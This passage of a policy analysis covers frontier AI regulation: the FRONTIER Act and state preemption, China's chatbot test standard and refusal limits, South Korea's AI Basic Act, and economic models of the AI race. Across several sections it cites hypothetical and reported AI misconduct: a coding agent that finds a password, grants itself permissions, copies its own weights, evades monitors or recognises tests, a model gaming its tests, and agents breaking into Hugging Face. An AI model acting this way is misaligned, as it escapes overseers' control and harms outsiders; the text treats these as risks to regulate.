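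By then, Colorado had rewritten its act, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The episode, like the letter to Utah, suggests that federal pressure can influence even state laws it has no power to override, though the lawsuits may not have caused the change.

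The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements for frontier models. In early June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it could gain some legal force through California's SB 53, which would require a signatory that wrote the external auditor into its published framework to keep that promise.

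### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It paired federal safety rules with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois.

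OpenAI proposed a similar plan, called "reverse federalism", in the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A developer that already complies with those laws would lose little and would gain protection from stricter state laws.

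The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. They introduced the frontier safety bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

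| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission an annual audit; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
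| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The bill would strengthen SB 53's central mechanism in two ways. First, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with whatever promises it chose to make. The protection would depend on how demanding those requirements were. Second, the annual audit would check whether a company followed its framework, while the verification organisation would assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

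If the coding agent's developer promised only to run a short test and ran it, the company would pass the audit. A verification organisation could still report that the test was too short for an agent that works for hours, or that the agent probably recognised that it was being tested.

The organisation would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard comes closer to requiring a particular result than anything in SB 53. It is also very hard to apply, because the organisation would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small and uncertain chance of losing control of a model, and two competent organisations could easily disagree.

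The organisation would report to the Under Secretary and the company at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the organisation would have another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but it sets no fine for falling short of the acceptable level. A company could therefore receive a bad report, publish it with redactions and carry on. Verification organisations would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main incentive to be strict would be the risk of losing their licence.

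In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. If a verification organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on fresh findings. The company could ask for a hearing and, after a final order, go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison.

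This power would clearly cover a model still in testing, whereas lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act does. But it applies only when a catastrophe is imminent, so it would not cover an agent that evaded its monitors in a way that could not yet cause mass harm, however badly aligned the agent was. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

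### What preemption would change for a developer

Section 9 of the bill would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

The FRONTIER Act's prohibition covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. The word "new" still leaves room to argue that SB 53 is exempt, because it is older than the bill. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas the prohibition covers. The three-year preemption clause that Fiefia objected to, as Keith reports, comes from the June draft. The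 bill as introduced has no time limit, so it would block state laws indefinitely, though on fewer subjects than the draft.

The federal duties would mostly be stricter for the largest developers. These developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The developer of the coding agent would have to report the copied weights, which SB 53 might not require. Annual audits would begin a year after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the audits would start at about the same time as Illinois's.

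The federal bill would reduce some companies' obligations. A developer with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $800 million on AI over three years counts as large in California, so it must publish a framework and follow it. The federal bill would not count it as large, because its spending is below $1 billion, and California could no longer enforce its own rule. The opposite case is probably more common at the frontier, where a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could be exempt from California's framework duty but covered by the federal one.

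Section 9 also has no starting date, so its preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit would begin a year later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. A developer could therefore go up to a year without a state or federal duty to follow its framework. This may be a drafting oversight, and Congress could fix it by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force.

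The bill's most important effect may be to block future state laws. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The Carnegie Endowment drew attention to smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. If such models became dangerous but were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress, not the Under Secretary or the states, could extend the disclosure, audit and reporting duties to their developers.

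On November 19 Trahan proposed a different kind of preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not yet released the full text.

If federal law set only a minimum, a developer would have to meet it everywhere, along with any stricter rule in a state where it operates. California could revive SB 1047's pre-training duties, and New York could revive its ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk. Deciding which law is stricter would be difficult. SB 53 gives companies more time to report an incident than the federal bill does, but it requires frameworks from some companies that the bill would exempt. If courts compared the laws as a whole, California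 might lose the framework rule along with the slower deadline. Comparing each duty separately would protect more people, but developers would have more rules to track.

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, wants a single standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. His association's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. A federal floor would not create a single standard, because states could still set stricter rules. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. According to Keith, Butler expected ordinary legal doctrine to resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal rules. If Congress did match those protections, companies would have little extra to do under a floor, at least until a state went further.

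The midterm elections in November 2026 made a floor more likely to pass the House. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Citing Politico, it reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Many alignment researchers worry most about this risk, because a misaligned model could pass its faults on to its successor.

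Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the House. He wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, plans to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, much as SB 1047 would have.

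None of this is law, and passing it will be difficult. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 13 Republicans to join them. The president would then have to sign the bill. He has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws and is unlikely to welcome a bill that protects the strictest of them.

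## What China and South Korea require

Under China's national standard for chatbots and similar services, a model should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. The accompanying test method also limits how often the model may refuse harmless questions. The European and American laws make developers look for dangerous behaviour and report on it, but they set no minimum score.

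### Filing before release

The legal basis for China's requirements is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government agencies issued together. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

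Article 4 requires a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes ethnic hatred. Providers must also take effective steps to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and make the output more accurate.

Article 14 comes unusually close to requiring alignment work. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it to the authorities and correct the fault through measures such as training the model further.

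Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities under Article 17. The phrase is vague but seems broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The article doesn't say that filing must come before launch, but launching first would be unwise because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can take down public services that haven't filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. A company that only builds an application on someone else's filed model registers with a local office instead.

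By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025)). The procedure hasn't stopped companies from launching products, but it delays them. Officials in Beijing say the average wait there is two months, after efforts to shorten it (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Neither the EU nor California makes a developer wait for an official decision before release, although opponents of Western rules often warn of losing ground to China.

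### Thirty-one risks and three question banks

The measures don't explain how to tell whether a model upholds the required values, but a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, does. The standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 (2024), the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had published under the same title.

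The new standard is formally "recommended", but its introduction lists support for the filing process among its purposes, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to file. The EU's Code of Practice is similar in this respect.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Developers test for them with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they update at least once a month. The questions must cover every language and medium the service supports.

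| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
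| Failure in sensitive services, such as medicine or finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a developer with a bank of 2,000 chooses the subjects of the other 870.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups of risks. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The second bank stops a developer from making a model safe by having it refuse every sensitive question.

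### What a developer does before filing

A company that wants to file a text chatbot starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website, it checks a sample and rejects the site if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters all the data it has collected. Under the standard's test method, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

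The company then tests the trained model. The sample sizes and pass marks below are the standard's minimums, and the scores are invented.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, graded by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 880 | 940 | 935 |
| Acceptable answers, graded by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 910 | 950 | 945 |
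| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 279 | 294 | 291 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 9 | 24 | 12 |

In the first test, the model fails the human grading and refuses too few of the dangerous questions. The company identifies which risks caused the failures and has staff prepare examples of better answers. A second person must approve each example. Engineers then train the model further on these examples, a step called safety fine-tuning.

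In the second test, the model gives more acceptable answers but also refuses 24 of the 300 harmless questions, or 8%, when the limit is 5%. This common side effect is a form of alignment tax, which the Chinese standard is unusual in capping. The company adds examples of harmless questions with full answers, trains the model again and passes all four checks. It can now file, but it must assess the model again after every important update.

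A filter on the chatbot's answers wouldn't have helped, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model itself produces, before any other processing. The company must also screen what users type, but the 90% threshold applies to the model's own output. The standard therefore requires alignment work more directly than anything in the EU's Code, which lets a developer leave a model unchanged and control the risk with safeguards outside it.

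Not all of these numbers have the same force. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the size of the question banks and the two refusal limits come from an appendix "for reference". On refusals, the main text only requires a model to refuse clearly extreme questions and answer all others.

### What the score can hide

The pass mark applies to the average score across all the risks. If one risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. A developer could therefore file a chatbot that reliably gives dangerous medical advice, if it did well on everything else.

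Developers also write their own questions and grade the answers. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't require developers to keep training questions separate from final test questions. A model trained this way may learn the right answers to familiar questions without behaving any better on new ones, as the coding model learned to pass its tests without writing working software. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem, as long as the new questions really differ from the old.

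Officials can check a company's claims. Under the interim measures, a provider must cooperate with inspections and explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. The authorities can order corrections and suspend the service if the provider refuses. But in an introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET wrote that it was unclear whether China could enforce the stricter parts while its companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

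### How far the standard reaches loss of control

The 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers, and none of them covers a model that evades monitoring, deceives its developer or copies its own weights. A coding agent that finds a password and grants itself a permission could pass every check in the table, because the test method grades answers to questions and doesn't place the agent in a computer system where it could find a password.

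A few of the standard's provisions come closer to requiring alignment work. Developers must regularly check a model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behavior) and remove any they find, for example by further training. They must also keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. Services for critical infrastructure or automatic control need safeguards that match the risk. But the standard sets no pass mark for any of these requirements.

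It also has no pass mark for how well a model responds to what the user intends, the quality closest to the ordinary meaning of alignment. The developer only has to take technical measures to improve this. Because the interim measures apply only to public services, they don't cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research.

### Human-like companions

Testing a chatbot's answers one at a time also misses harm that builds up over a long relationship with it. The 2023 measures already required providers to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to generative AI. China has since written separate rules for services that imitate human personality and conversation. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) described these rules as still being planned in late 2025. They took effect in July 2026, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

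Chambers reports that companion services must undergo a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) once they pass certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. App stores must verify compliance before they list a service, which gives the regulator an easy way to reach small developers. Few such services seem to have filed so far. The CAC counted only one human-like interaction service among the 133 services that completed the filing in September and October 2026.

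### South Korea's framework act

South Korea's approach is much closer to Europe's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, supports the industry and also imposes duties on companies. The strictest safety duties apply only to very large models, and the act's implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

The developer of a model covered by these duties must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't require a particular test score. The coding agent's developer would have to consider how the agent might cause harm, which the Chinese standard doesn't require, but would have much more freedom to decide what to do about it.

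The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. A company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The act's influence on alignment will therefore depend on how precisely the ministry words its orders and whether companies want to stay on good terms with it.

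### Who decides what counts as acceptable

China's approach has the practical advantage that an official can show a chatbot missed the limit, for example by refusing 24 of 300 harmless questions, without disputing the company's own estimate of risk. Checking this takes a list of questions and some people to grade the answers, whereas the EU's AI Office needs scarce specialists to judge a developer's reasoning about loss of control.

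Chinese regulators can act on a large scale. Merits & Tree reports that the first stage of one CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That figure is weak evidence about the standard itself, because the campaign covered many kinds of abuse and a product can break the rules without failing a test.

In China, the state defines which answers are unacceptable. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, find that the interim measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content, and the standard puts political content first in its list of risks. CSET, which translated a related draft standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, noted that the draft treats the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. Human Rights in China objects in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026*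 (2026) that political requirements are becoming part of the design of AI systems.

The refusal limits may even strengthen this control. Under the standard, a model should answer ordinary questions about China's political system without harming the national image. If it refused instead, users could at least notice that information was missing. Accuracy also depends partly on agreement with "mainstream perception", which makes it harder for a model to report a well-founded minority view.

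Such a model is aligned with the state's wishes, which can conflict with those of its user. Someone who asks for an honest account of a political scandal may get a fluent answer that leaves out the main facts. The same training methods and pass marks would work equally well for a rule most people would support, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. The case for using them therefore depends on who chooses the list of risks and whether the public can challenge that choice.

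Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek had some say in the Chinese list because they helped to draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In the EU, California and South Korea, lawmakers define the broad risks and leave developers to set most of the detailed limits. This keeps governments from dictating a chatbot's opinions, but it gives private companies much of the power to decide how much risk the public should accept.

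Choosing which values to require should be easier for loss of control, because hardly anyone wants a model that copies itself to an outside server or deceives its testers. A government could ban such behaviour without taking political sides, but it is also the hardest behaviour to test for, since the model may recognise the test.

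## The case for binding duties in the public interest

Supporters of binding duties argue that developers left to themselves will do too little alignment work, even though no developer wants to lose control of its own model. Most of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders, who can't see what the developer knows about its model. A developer that takes its time risks falling behind its competitors. And no company could pay for a catastrophe after the fact, so the threat of a lawsuit deters developers too little.

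### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost that falls on people who take no part in the activity that causes it. A September 2026 opinion article in The National traces the idea to Arthur Cecil Pigou, a British economist who wrote about industrialisation more than a century ago. Factory owners paid for coal and wages but not for the damage their smoke did to their neighbours' health, so factories produced too much smoke.

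A developer is in a similar position when its model harms someone who neither built nor bought it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer may lose customers and reputation, but the victim bears the rest of the damage.

The comparison has limits, as The National points out. People could see the smoke, trace it to a factory and measure it, so a government could eventually put a price on it. Developers can't always predict what a model will do, and the damage may become clear only after release. That makes it hard to charge a developer in advance for the harm its model might cause, which favours rules that prevent the harm, though it is just as hard to judge how much to spend on prevention.

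### A game with two developers

Competition makes the problem worse, as a simple game with invented numbers can show. Two developers each choose whether to finish their alignment work before release (careful) or skip much of it (fast). If both make the same choice, they share the market and earn 50 each. If only one is fast, it earns 80 and the careful one earns 20.

Each fast developer also adds a 10% chance of an accident in which each of the two developers loses 20 and everyone else loses 1,000. One developer's decision to be fast therefore causes an average loss of 2 for each developer and 100 for everyone else.

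| | Developer A | Developer B | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A fast, B careful | 78 | 18 | −100 | −4 |
| Both fast | 46 | 46 | −200 | −108 |

If B is careful, A earns 78 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 46 by being fast and 18 by being careful. A earns 28 more by being fast whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both are therefore fast and earn 46, although each would earn 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same outcome as a race to the bottom, which leaves safety below what is best for society and below what the companies themselves would prefer.

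The 1,000 that everyone else stands to lose doesn't affect either developer's decision, and both would still be fast if it were zero or a million.

Now suppose a law obliges both developers to be careful, and complying costs each of them extra in testing, paperwork and delay. Each earns 50 minus that cost, compared with 46 before, so the developers gain only if the cost is less than 4 each. Before compliance costs, the total for society rises from −108 to 100, a gain of 208, or 104 per developer. Society therefore gains as long as the cost is less than 104 each.

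If the duty costs between 4 and 104, it is worth having, but both developers have a reason to oppose it. Industry opposition is therefore weak evidence that a rule costs too much, and developers may support a rule only because it costs them little.

The upper figure is too favorable to regulation, though. Developers would lose money under a duty that cost more than 50, and they would presumably leave the market. The game also omits how customers benefit from the models. If the duty delays a useful medical model by a year, the harm to patients should count against the duty.

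The two developers could instead promise each other to be careful, but each would gain 28 by breaking the promise. This is the main reason supporters want a binding duty. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply a similar argument to his proposal in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a government agency supervises it. An AI version without that support would have much less power over a company that decided not to comply.

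### When the duty is incomplete

This assumes that the duty removes the accident risk entirely. If it removes only half, the developers gain only if the cost is below 2 each, and society gains only if the cost is below 52. If the duty produces documents but leaves the models as risky as before, any cost is a loss.

A duty that costs each developer 10 would need to remove about a tenth of the risk to be worth having. That result depends heavily on the invented figure of 1,000 for what an accident costs everyone else. If that cost were 100, the same duty would have to remove about 71% of the risk. People may agree on how well these laws work and still disagree about whether they are worth having because they expect accidents of very different sizes.

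Now suppose there is a third developer outside the law, which is always fast and takes 30 from each careful rival, as in the original game. Before the law, all three are fast, and each earns 44 after accidents. Once the law binds two of them, those two earn 18 each, before any compliance costs, and the third earns 108. Everyone else still benefits, because their expected loss falls from 300 to 100. But each company bound by the law earns 26 less than before, which gives it a strong reason to lobby against the law or move. And if the third developer's new business led it to take more risks, and its own chance of an accident rose from 10% to 30%, everyone else would be no safer than before the law.

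*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests reaching such developers through the chips they need. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many of the steps in making these chips can be done by only one to three companies in the world. The plan would be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary. It would also not work on a country that could make its own advanced chips.

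### Economic models of the race

In 2026 economists published several more detailed models of this competition. These theoretical models show what follows from certain assumptions and don't measure how AI companies behave. They broadly support the claim that competition reduces safety, but they differ on how much compulsion is needed to counter this effect.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. As more companies join, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI.

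This can happen in the two-developer game too. If each developer's own loss from an accident rises from 20 to 260, each expects to lose 2 when both are fast. A developer that switched to being careful would lose 6, and one that left the market would lose 26, because its rival's accidents would still hurt it. Both therefore keep racing at a loss. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this may help explain why some company leaders warn about their own technology and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions.

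Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in this model, fewer competitors or a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, as well as safety duties. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are few companies, because it also leaves them less computing power for safety. They also find that a company that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down. In the simple game, such a commitment never slows rivals, because going fast is their best response whatever the others do.

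Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two companies each choose a development speed from zero to one at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

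The result depends on λ, a summary of the risk that the companies run by racing. It also depends on α, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are two cutoffs:

$$\text{lower cutoff} = (1-g)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \text{upper cutoff} = (1-g)\,\alpha$$

Below the lower cutoff, the companies race, and no arrangement that keeps them at the pace of safety is stable. Above the upper cutoff, keeping pace with safety is stable and racing flat out is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

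In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which puts the companies in the middle zone. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would earn 0.3448, about 1.5% more, if it raced from the start. The example was hand-picked, but it shows that a fairly small penalty could sometimes change a company's decision.

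The case for compulsion is weaker in the middle zone, where companies that expect restraint from each other will hold back willingly. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about building superintelligence. If disaster is likely enough, or bad enough for the racers themselves, the race becomes a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will. By the essay's calculation, someone who considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual halt once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. An agreement then needs verification more than punishment, so the most useful legal duties would be disclosure and inspection.

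But this reasoning applies only to disasters that would hurt the developers themselves. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs companies only their own profits, and they note that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the losses to society. An accident that ruined thousands of outsiders but left the developer in business would count as a small risk in their model, where companies race when the risk is small. The case for binding duties is therefore probably stronger for serious accidents that a developer could survive than for disasters that would end the world.

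### Safety rules without a speed limit

The models also show a problem with the laws described so far, which require safety work but don't limit how fast a company develops its next AI system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. The laboratories spend half their computing power on making their systems more capable and 5% on safety, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share spent on capabilities at the level best for the three jointly, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

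These figures aren't forecasts, because the 75% starting risk is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule cuts the risk to about 4%. The comparison between policies is therefore more informative than the risk levels.

If only one of the three laboratories adopts the slower pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, which supports the claim that restraint has to bind every laboratory.

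Gan also tests a rule that makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety but does not limit its speed. The laboratories respond by raising their research share to 75%, the most the rule allows. The risk falls only to about 54%, compared with 4% when the same safety share is combined with a speed limit. A safety duty still helps in this model, but the race cancels part of the benefit.

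The size of that effect is doubtful. In the model, the laboratories gain nothing from serving customers, so they can freely divert computing power from them. A real company needs revenue from its customers and would probably speed up less. Slowing down also helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. If it doesn't, a slower race only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories.

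### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows which tests its model failed, how long the tests ran and what its unreleased models can do. Customers, rivals and governments mostly know only what the developer tells them. If customers can't tell a careful developer's model from a fast developer's, they won't pay more for it, and the careful developer can't recover the cost of the extra work.

Secrecy also makes restraint among rivals harder to sustain. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies see each other's progress only after a delay, and a company can use that delay to build a lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle zone, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. The FRONTIER Act's regular reports on internal use would shorten the delay. But below the lower cutoff, companies race no matter how much they know about each other.

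An earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has more complicated implications for lawmakers. It assumes that a company that stops developing can't start again. If news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, or the companies trust each other too little, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow its example in time. But at moderate levels of trust, slightly faster news can make things worse, because each company then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. The paper quotes Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

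Disclosure can't reveal what the developer doesn't know. A company that never tested whether its coding agent would copy its own weights has nothing to report, and a pure disclosure rule may even reward it for not testing. So the information argument supports duties to evaluate a model, like those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, more strongly than duties to publish.

### Whether customers already pay for alignment

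One objection is that the market already rewards alignment. A bank won't buy a model that invents account balances, and a software company won't keep an agent that deletes its files.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies are willing to pay for a safer model or train it further themselves. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

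The developer may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Suppose an improvement costs it 6 and saves the agencies 10 in total. If bargaining over fees gives the developer half of the savings, it earns 5 and won't make the improvement, although the developer and the agencies together would gain 4. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but that a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

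The objection is partly right, because customers do pay for reliability. But the developer may invest too little even when all the harm falls on its own customers, and Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks by design. Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The agent that finds a password and uses it without permission may even appeal more to customers, if it finishes the work sooner and the password isn't theirs.

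### Whether liability or insurance could do the job

Another objection is that courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, without rules about evaluations. In the two-developer game, a fast developer that had to compensate everyone else would expect to pay 100, so it would earn −22 against a careful rival instead of the 50 it could earn by being careful. Both developers would therefore be careful, and each could decide for itself how. That freedom is an advantage because a developer knows its own model better than a regulator does.

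The result changes if the developer can't pay in full. Suppose it could pay at most 200 before going bankrupt. Its expected bill falls from 100 to 20, and it earns more by being fast than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (58 compared with 50) or fast (26 compared with 18). The developer therefore chooses to be fast again, and its victims recover at most a fifth of their losses.

It doesn't have to be able to pay the full 1,000 to be deterred, however. Being fast is worth 28 to it, so a 10% chance of losing more than 280 is enough. A company the size of Google could cover $1 billion of property damage, the threshold above which a risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53. The argument that companies can't pay is strongest for much larger disasters and for smaller developers.

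Two other weaknesses of liability affect large companies as well. Victims may not win their case, because it is unclear whether the company that built the model, the one that deployed it or the person who used it should be responsible. If victims win only half the time, the developer must stand to lose more than 560 instead of 280. The deterrent also depends on how likely the developer thinks an accident is. A developer that puts its own risk at 1% instead of 10% expects to pay 10, even if it could pay in full, so it chooses to be fast. Liability therefore deters overconfident developers least, and they are the most likely to cause an accident. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes on risky development also fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

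Insurance could correct some of this. An insurer covering the full 1,000 would charge a fast developer at least 100 and a careful one very little, whatever the developers believed. But a company that can lose only 200 has no reason to pay 100 for cover against a loss that costs it 20 on average, so the law would have to make the insurance compulsory, which would itself be a binding duty.

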